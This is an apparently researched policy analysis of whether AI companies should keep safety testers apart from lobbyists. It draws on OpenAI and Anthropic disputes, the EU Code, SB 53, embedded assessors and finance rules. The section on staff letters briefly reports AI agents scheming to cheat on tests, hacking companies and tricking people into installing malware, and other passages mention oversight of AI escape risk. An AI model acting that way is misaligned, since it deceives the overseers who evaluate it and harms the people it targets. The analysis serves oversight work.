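In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*).

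OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Shortly after Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff in a memo that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects" (Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*).

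Both accounts could be true, because a team with a wider scope may spend more time on work that helps the company politically. Most of Wired's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a job over a dispute are not neutral about it. The dispute also concerned economists rather than safety testers. Still, the critics accused OpenAI of withholding research, not falsifying it, and lawmakers would find that problem hard to detect because they can't ask about a study that the company never published.

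OpenAI's safety researchers and lobbyists also seemed to disagree. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that an unnamed but prominent AI safety leader saw a growing split between the company's research organisation and its government affairs team. The researchers often published reports on the risks of AI, while the lobbyists had opposed SB 53. OpenAI said it would rather have uniform national rules. One person's impression is weak evidence of a split, and someone can believe both that AI is dangerous and that 50 different state laws would be a bad way to control it.

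Better evidence of a split emerged a year later. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI welcomed the internal debate but said that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology.

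This disagreement helped lawmakers because they could hear from researchers who did not repeat the lobbyists' position. A manager in charge of both groups might have settled the matter before anyone outside heard about it. But the disagreement also made OpenAI's lobbyists less useful to officials. Policymakers complained that AI companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others, and one person close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

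The researchers' influence probably came more from their market value than from the reporting line. Some of the industry's most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies are afraid to lose them. A safety tester who is easier to replace might not be able to contradict the lobbyists as freely.

### Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

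Anthropic has usually asked for more regulation, and critics distrust it for that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use a new model to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". He meant rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but half from one that earns $10 million.

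Sacks had raised a similar objection in September, when he said Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted companies to be careful because they might have to pay for harm their products cause, not because a regulator had to approve their models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Amodei argues for a law because voluntary promises do not bind competitors. He also points out that Anthropic has already taken some of the steps he recommends and has at times given up revenue for safety. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei replied that many of its customers were startups, so it had no reason to harm them. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spared smaller companies. The law does put its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million,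 although smaller companies that train very large models must publish a shorter report.

A revenue threshold like this addresses much of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's voluntary steps are weaker evidence of its motives, because a company that pays for safety before the law requires it probably cares about safety, but it also gains when its competitors have to pay. A rule can both protect the public and benefit the company that proposed it.

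*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a report in the conservative National Review, said Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In September, *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), an article in the left-leaning New Republic, called Trump foolish for saying that AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

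*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes two disputes in October that had already damaged trust in Anthropic. In late September, Amodei attended a gathering with Trump but did not mention that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents on government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening, a Friday. One official said Anthropic was "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

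An investigation of this kind takes time, and an early, incorrect warning could have hurt the company's credibility. But if the same person decides when to report an incident and also meets the president to discuss policy, outsiders will suspect that the meeting affected the timing. Giving testers and lobbyists separate managers could not prevent this suspicion, because Amodei was still in charge of both groups.

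The other dispute was about a draft AI safety bill from Anthropic. It would have overridden state AI laws, something the company had broadly opposed, and it defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths. After a backlash, a senior member of Anthropic's policy staff retreated from parts of the bill. The company said it had opposed overriding state laws only in the absence of strict federal ones. SB 53 already used a similar death threshold, and its sponsors were not trying to protect the industry, so some of the anger was probably about who had proposed the figure.

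### Which channels of influence would a shared department strengthen?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture more carefully than Sacks did. Capture occurs only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, so a company that persuades legislators to pass a good law has not captured them. The definition also covers lobbying for weak rules or none, which worried most of the 17 AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy reflected capture at the time. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture to serve their own interests.

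The experts named several channels through which companies influence policy. The table gives the six most common and a judgement about each.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | How it works | Would a shared department strengthen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials work on | Yes, if the manager chooses tests that draw attention to particular problems |
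| Advocacy | 13 | Companies ask officials for particular policies | Somewhat, because lobbyists would be better informed |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence outside researchers | Very little |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn | Yes, more than any other channel |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire | Somewhat, if scientists present the company's requests |
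| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage | Very little |

These numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it affects policy. Wei and colleagues deliberately interviewed no employees of general-purpose model developers, so the experts were judging the companies from outside.

A shared department would make it easiest to control what officials learn, because one executive would run both the tests and the contacts with government. That executive could delay a report until after a vote, leave out an awkward result or decide not to run a test. Officials could find this hard to notice, since they would see only the tests the company chose to describe.

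Agenda-setting is less obviously harmful. Graham's testimony drew attention to cyberattacks, and few people would say that Congress should have ignored them. But a company may study the problems that support its policy goals more thoroughly than the ones that don't. If a company wanted limits on chip exports, its lobbyists might prefer a study of Chinese hackers to a study of how its chatbot affects teenagers. Both studies could be accurate, but legislators would get a distorted idea of which risks matter most.

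A company can also gain influence by hiring people whom officials trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the experts who wrote the California report, became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer 14 months after it came out. His hiring is not evidence that the report favoured Anthropic. But an official who respects his earlier work may listen more willingly to Anthropic, and would probably do so whether or not Cuéllar managed any testers.

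### How people treat interested sources

Experiments in medicine and psychology give some idea of how listeners react to a conflict of interest. In a study published in 2012 by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of trials of invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and who had paid for it. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, a public funder, had paid. Doctors preferred drugs from more rigorous trials, but they marked down company-funded trials whether or not they were rigorous.

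Lawmakers might similarly dismiss good safety tests because of who ran them. But the doctors compared a company with a public body, whereas separating testers from lobbyists would only move the testers to another part of the same company. A legislator who already distrusts Google may not care which vice-president a tester reports to. Kesselheim's result therefore supports outside testing more strongly than it supports separate departments.

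A company could instead keep the shared department and be open about it, but disclosure can backfire. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested values to them. When the advisers were paid for the accuracy of the students' guesses, their suggestions averaged about $16. When the advisers were paid for high guesses, the average rose to about $20 if the students weren't told about the conflict and about $24 if they were.

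The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers discounted the advice too little, and their guesses were worse than when they hadn't been told of the conflict. If the same thing happened at an AI company, a note in a system card saying that the testers work for the head of global affairs could make the testers and the readers less careful.

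The students were strangers who made their guesses without learning how good the advice had been. AI companies, by contrast, deal with the same committees for years, and outsiders can check some of their claims once a model is public, so exaggeration is riskier for them. Disclosure can also change which conflicts people accept. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A company that had to publish its testers' reporting line might change it.

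Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that listeners will learn less from a biased speaker. A calculation shows that some of the speaker's messages lose more credibility than others. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that testers raise an alarm about 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. A model then has an 82% chance of being dangerous if testers raise an alarm, and about a 3% chance if they don't.

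Now suppose an official thinks the testers' manager, who lobbies against regulation, would suppress half of all alarms. After an alarm, the official should still put the chance of danger at 82%, because the manager had no reason to invent it. But without an alarm, the official should now put the chance at 12%, even if the manager has never suppressed anything. If the company instead lobbies for strict rules, and the official thinks the manager would turn half of all reassuring results into alarms, the chance of danger is still 3% without an alarm but only 31% after one.

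Officials can put the most trust in findings that hurt the company's political case. Anthropic's report on the spying campaign was embarrassing because it showed that attackers had got past the company's safeguards. But it also supported the company's requests for government testing and chip controls, so a sceptical official had reason to discount it a little.

### Staff who speak without the lobbyists

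In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A copy of the first day's signature list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signers, and the total soon passed 1,200.

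Lawmakers learned from the letter that concern about the speed of AI research was common among AI researchers. A lobbyist could not have shown this as convincingly, because officials expect lobbyists to say whatever their company wants. But the letter contained no test results. Employees usually can't publish confidential findings on their own, so legislators can learn from a letter that experts are worried, but not whether they are right.

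The signers' independence is also hard to judge. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI development, so the letter did not clearly contradict the leadership of at least one of the companies. But 267 of the first day's signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have wanted privacy. That October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi described this as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits, although nothing connects the firings to the letter.

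A letter like this bypasses the lobbyists, but it turns its signers into advocates. A tester who has publicly asked for slower development may later have to decide whether a borderline model is dangerous. The company's product managers could then say that the tester wanted an alarming answer, just as critics would say that a tester who reports to a lobbyist wanted a reassuring one. Testers could avoid this by describing what they have found and leaving the requests to other people.

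Some lawmakers already treat evidence and requests differently. In September 2026, five sponsors of state AI safety laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on AI companies to agree on a way to pace development that outsiders could verify. They were alarmed by a series of reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and they did not mention the employees' letter. One of the five was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and computer scientist. When OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published the company's proposals for regulation, Bores called them vague and said that OpenAI ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

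## What do laws and outside assessors already require?

Legislators require AI companies to publish a good deal about their safety work, but have made few rules about who inside a company should do it. Neither the EU's code of practice for AI developers nor California's SB 53 contains a rule on lobbying or government relations. The EU code limits which executives can supervise safety work, but it does so to keep that work independent of the people who build models.

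### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may use other ways instead (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

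Companies that sign must divide responsibility for systemic risk among different levels of the organisation. The Code describes one division that it presumes to be good enough:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risk belongs to the executives whose work creates it, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
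- **Assurance**, meaning checks on whether the whole system works, belongs to someone like a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

Banks separate risk officers from traders in a similar way. Under these rules, a head of global affairs could do the monitoring job because that person does not build models, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind and oversees Gemini, could not. The Code therefore partly supports Google's 2026 transfer, at least if the transferred team's work counts as monitoring.

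Other parts of the chapter are less helpful to Google. Companies must give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. If the transferred testers can no longer learn what the Gemini developers are doing, as they feared, Google could struggle to meet that requirement. Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture, one sign of which is that safety staff have the incentives and independence to assess risks without bias. A regulator could cite that provision to object if the testers' manager earns a bonus for defeating a bill. But the wording is general, and a company could reply that the manager never interferes.

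The safety framework that companies give the Commission's AI Office must describe how they have divided these responsibilities. The public may see only a summary.

### State laws in the US

California's law, in force since January 2026, lets each company decide who reports to whom. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. A company could meet this requirement by describing a single department that both tests models and lobbies.

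However, a large developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework that testers would never report to a lobbyist, it would have to publish and justify any decision to drop that promise. These obligations also give a cautious legal department a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

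SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which appears to cover what a lobbyist tells a legislator. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a lobbyist who repeats a softened finding without knowing it was softened would probably be protected. The company would find it harder to plead good faith if the lobbyist's manager also ran the testing team and had read the original result. A shared manager might therefore increase the company's legal risk, which is an argument for separation that shareholders could accept.

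From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state gave oversight to its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and so has experience with independent compliance officers.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits' value for examining reporting lines will depend on what the auditors measure. If they check whether a company follows its own framework, one that has promised nothing about reporting lines cannot fail on that point.

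METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might satisfy several regulators with one document. It draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53, and its section on responsibility covers the Code's three topics: who is responsible, what resources they get, and risk culture. Companies that sell models in both the EU and California may find it easiest to apply the stricter European rules everywhere. They would then separate monitoring from research, but would still have no specific duty to separate monitoring from lobbying.

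### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company. The idea spread quickly in the autumn of 2026, after Amodei committed Anthropic to it in September and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using earlier versions internally for months, and a dangerous one could already have caused harm. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about those by testing the model alone.

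In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive information.

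METR used these rights within weeks. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts with the full evidence were uncertain.

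In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to this kind of dependence. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature until more evidence is public. If Cotra is right, an assessor often replaces a company's private judgement with another one. The assessor's judgement is still worth having if the assessor has less reason than the company to be lenient.

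Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports do not cover ordinary friendships.

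It is also difficult to fund evaluators without compromising their independence. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. A month earlier, it had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it might lose customers if one of its findings slowed the industry. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

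### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI used to have more control over what outside testers published. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contracts required written approval before a tester disclosed anything, and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, but never made payment depend on the results.

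OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four work within an agreed scope. The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Access | Publication | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Risk assessments, with no veto | Anthropic can require redactions |
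| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports | Restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Findings on misbehaviour in that run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
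| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons as the work progresses | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, including results about internal models that the public will not see.

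Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. He compared Goodfire's part to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Of Apollo's terms, this one matters most for the relationship between testers and lobbyists. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that a manager asked in person for a gentler conclusion because of an upcoming vote. Apollo would have no document to rely on, so OpenAI would have to confirm the embarrassing story before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how that limited its conclusions.

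The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken about a manager's motives and a published rumour could do lasting damage. But pressure on a tester is likely to leave less written evidence than a fault in a model, so the rule makes such pressure especially hard to report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. That right helps readers only if they can tell an innocent limit from a suspicious one. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential.

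### Can assessors replace separation inside the company?

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May, METR (2026), an outside assessor, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen some non-public material, so it could judge the argument better than most readers, but its review came about three months after the report. An embedded assessor could raise the same objection sooner, perhaps before a release, though the company would still make the decision.

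Assessors can also catch slanted wording. In a report published in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and the company thought a higher true figure was plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

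The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Nothing suggests a lobbyist chose the wording. Having separate managers might not have changed it, because a chief executive or product manager could have preferred it too. An outsider with access to both versions had to point out the difference.

Assessors are much less likely to notice that a test was never run than that its conclusion was softened. If a manager softens the conclusion of a completed test, someone can still reanalyse the raw results, but there may be nothing to analyse if the manager discourages a test or a worried tester decides not to mention a problem. Suppose a manager softens six conclusions and discourages four tests in a year. If assessors recheck half of the completed tests, they will find three of these ten cases on average, assuming they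 recognise every softened conclusion they see.

The prospect of a recheck should make managers more careful about conclusions, but it might also lead them to apply pressure earlier and avoid putting it in writing. Structural separation reduces both kinds of pressure because the lobbying manager no longer controls the tester's pay and tasks. It has little effect on pressure from the chief executive, which an outside assessor can more easily resist.

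The OpenAI assessors' agreed tasks don't cover the company's lobbying either, only its training, models and monitoring. To find out whether political goals affected a safety decision, someone would have to compare the test results with what the company was telling officials at the time. Anthropic's plans are broader. It wants embedded evaluators to follow deployment decisions, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator with that access could ask who had commented on a draft finding.

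### Protection for whistleblowers

A tester may witness a manager asking for a softer finding even if no document records the request. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) lists whistleblower protection among the principles behind it. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would cover most of the testers in this dispute. They can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

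Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This lets testers raise concerns without going through a manager who also lobbies. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised the secure channel and the requirement to post employees' rights at work, but thought the law fell short overall.

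The law's whistleblower protections have at least two gaps that bear on lobbying. An employee is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee asked to replace "likely" with "possible" in a report might not meet either condition. The protections also exclude a lobbyist who realised that the company was misleading a committee, because assessing risk is not part of a lobbyist's job. The lobbyist would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

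Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In Britain, a contract cannot lawfully prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include telling the right authority that someone's health or safety is in danger. The non-disparagement agreement that DeepMind's London staff objected to could not override that right, although it might still discourage people who do not know the law from reporting dangers.

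Even a well-protected employee must be confident enough to accuse an employer, and may struggle to find another job in a small industry. Whistleblowing is therefore most useful when a company hides a clear danger. A tester whose manager keeps asking whether a borderline result is really so worrying may never be sure that anyone has done anything wrong.

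## Which forms of separation would suit an AI lab?

Wall Street's rules on analysts are the most detailed model an AI lab could copy, but analysts' work differs from safety testing. Some of the differences make separation more valuable at an AI lab, and others make it less valuable or harder to maintain.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Investors can check a stock rating against later prices. FINRA's *Research Analysts and Research Reports* (Rule 2241) requires a committee to review lead analysts' pay every year and to consider how well their recommended stocks performed. An AI company can rarely check a safety verdict this way. It never finds out what a model it held back would have done, and if it releases a model and nothing goes wrong, the testers may have been right or lucky.

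Suppose that each model a careful team approves has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each model a lenient team approves has a 2% chance. The lenient team would have to approve 35 models before it was more likely than not to have had a disaster. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a pace of about one major release every 110 days. At that pace, 35 releases would take more than ten years. The careful team would also have had a 30% chance of a disaster by then, so a single disaster would be weak evidence of leniency.

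This is probably the best reason to think separation matters more at an AI lab than at a bank. A lab can't rely on results to expose a biased team, so it has to protect the team's judgement in advance. But the same lack of feedback would hide the mistakes of a separate team that was too cautious.

Banks also have a regulator that can fine them for letting bankers influence analysts, whereas AI companies write many of their own safety rules and can change them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't explain such a change, outsiders can't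 easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

Separation is more necessary when a lab writes its own safety rules, because testers have no regulator's manual to point to when a colleague asks for leniency. It is also less reliable, because a lab that separates its staff voluntarily, without anything like the Global Settlement to bind it, can easily reverse the decision.

An AI company also can't put a figure on what it gains when testers word a finding gently before a vote, whereas a bank can count an underwriting fee. This weakens the case for separation, because testers have no equivalent of the banking bonus. It also makes one of finance's simplest remedies less useful. FINRA can forbid pay for work on particular deals because deals are easy to identify, but a company that forbids pay for political results has to decide what counts as a political result.

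Few people can test a frontier model for weapons risks. That is a good reason not to employ a second set of testers to advise the lobbyists, but the lobbyists can still put their questions to testers on a separate team. The shortage is a more serious problem for plans that separate testers from engineers.

A closer comparison within banking may be the staff who check a bank's own mathematical models, such as those that estimate loan losses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, calls for "effective challenge" by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. The earlier guidance asked for "incentives, competence, and influence", according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

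The regulators also write that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This counts against treating reorganisation as a solution, although they list misaligned reporting lines as a possible conflict of interest. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI. Its three conditions are still useful for judging the measures below, because testers who gain independence but lose expertise or standing may become less effective.

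### No lobbying goals in enforcers' pay

The easiest measure is to ensure that political results don't affect the bonuses, promotions or share awards of anyone who tests models or decides on releases. The rule has to cover their managers too, because testers would still have to please a manager who has political goals. At banks, the committee that approves analysts' pay has no members from investment banking and must record its reasons. An AI company could set up a similar committee without lobbyists.

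To judge the testers' work, the committee would need a substitute for share prices. It could check whether independent reruns of their tests gave the same results, and whether those tests should have caught problems that emerged after a release.

The company would lose little except the chance to reward testers whose testimony helped it win a vote. But a manager could evade the rule by setting a goal that doesn't mention politics, such as "constructive work with partner teams". Shares are a harder problem, because if a tester owns $2 million of the company's shares and a favourable law raises their value by 1%, the tester gains $20,000 without any bonus. Few labs could recruit good testers without offering shares, so although this measure removes the reward for pleasing a lobbyist, testers would still profit if the lobbying succeeded.

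### A board committee that protects jobs and budgets

A committee of directors could approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of safety enforcement, and set the team's budget, including its computing power. Banks let senior managers outside investment banking set the research budget, but at an AI lab nearly every senior manager has an interest in launches or legislation, so directors are a better choice. The committee would guard against the kind of dismissal that Paul Moore described at HBOS, and against the control over research money that Milton Shaw had at the Atomic Energy Commission.

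Few companies have published anything like this. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies on having a board risk committee, only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. These scores cover only what the companies published, so some may do more in practice.

Directors would have to spend more time on safety, and the company could not move people as quickly in an emergency. An executive could also weaken the team without changing its head or budget, by transferring its best testers, leaving vacancies unfilled, or giving its computing time to a late product. Google could move a whole team in 2026 without dismissing its leader. A committee with power only over dismissals would have had no say in that, so it needs to approve reorganisations as well.

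### A written record of contacts

Lobbyists have good reasons to talk to testers. A lab could allow these conversations but require a written record whenever policy staff raise a pending decision. The record would contain the question, the answer and the date, and someone outside both departments would keep it. Rule 2241 similarly exempts small firms from many of its structural rules but requires them to keep, for three years, any communications those rules would have covered.

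Lobbyists who know that a director or an embedded assessor may read their messages are less likely to ask for softer wording. The record also protects a lobbyist who only asked a question. And a tester who feels uneasy about a request can add an entry without having to accuse anyone or blow the whistle.

This measure is easy to evade. Policy staff can talk to testers over lunch, or ask a product manager to pass on their concerns. They can also step in before anyone considers a decision pending and argue about which tests the team should run. The company can address that last problem by starting the record when the testers begin to plan their work, but it can do little about informal conversations.

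### No edits from policy staff

FINRA bars bankers from reviewing research before publication. Other colleagues and the company covered in a report may check facts, but only in sections that omit the summary, rating and price target. Legal or compliance staff must see the complete draft before those sections are shared. If the analysts then want to change the rating or price target, they must explain why in writing and get permission.

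An AI lab could adopt nearly the same procedure. Policy staff could correct the description of a law in a draft system card. They would not see the testers' conclusion about whether a model had crossed a threshold until it was final, so a lobbyist couldn't change "likely" to "possible". The drawback is that some public reports would be clumsier, because policy staff often know how officials will misread a sentence.

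The exception for lawyers is the weak point, because at a company where one executive runs both legal work and lobbying, a political edit can be presented as a legal one. The exception works at a bank because the lawyers do not work for the bankers. Lobbyists can also leave the report unchanged and write their own two-page summary, which may be all that a busy official reads. The testers should therefore have the right to check such summaries before anyone sends them.

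### A right to brief officials

This measure would let testers describe their findings to officials without clearance from policy staff, though security staff might still remove details that would help an attacker. Lobbyists would find it harder to withhold an awkward result if the testers who produced it could mention it to a committee. The company would lose some control over its message, and its testers would lose working time. The right to speak should cover only the testers' findings, to keep them from becoming advocates.

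The Toys "R" Us case shows how a right to speak separately can fail. No analyst attended the bankers' pitch meetings, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014). But FINRA found that each firm understood its analyst's separate presentation would be a key factor in whether the firm won a role in the share sale. This gave the analysts a strong reason to agree with the bankers. A government that buys a lab's models, or decides whether the lab may export them, could give a tester a similar reason to agree with the lab's lobbyists, even if the lobbyists never contacted the tester.

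A company could also send only its most agreeable testers to brief officials, or use contracts to keep the others quiet. A right to brief officials would be of little use to a tester whose contract forbids criticism of the company. Of the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed, only Anthropic had promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

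### Separate divisions

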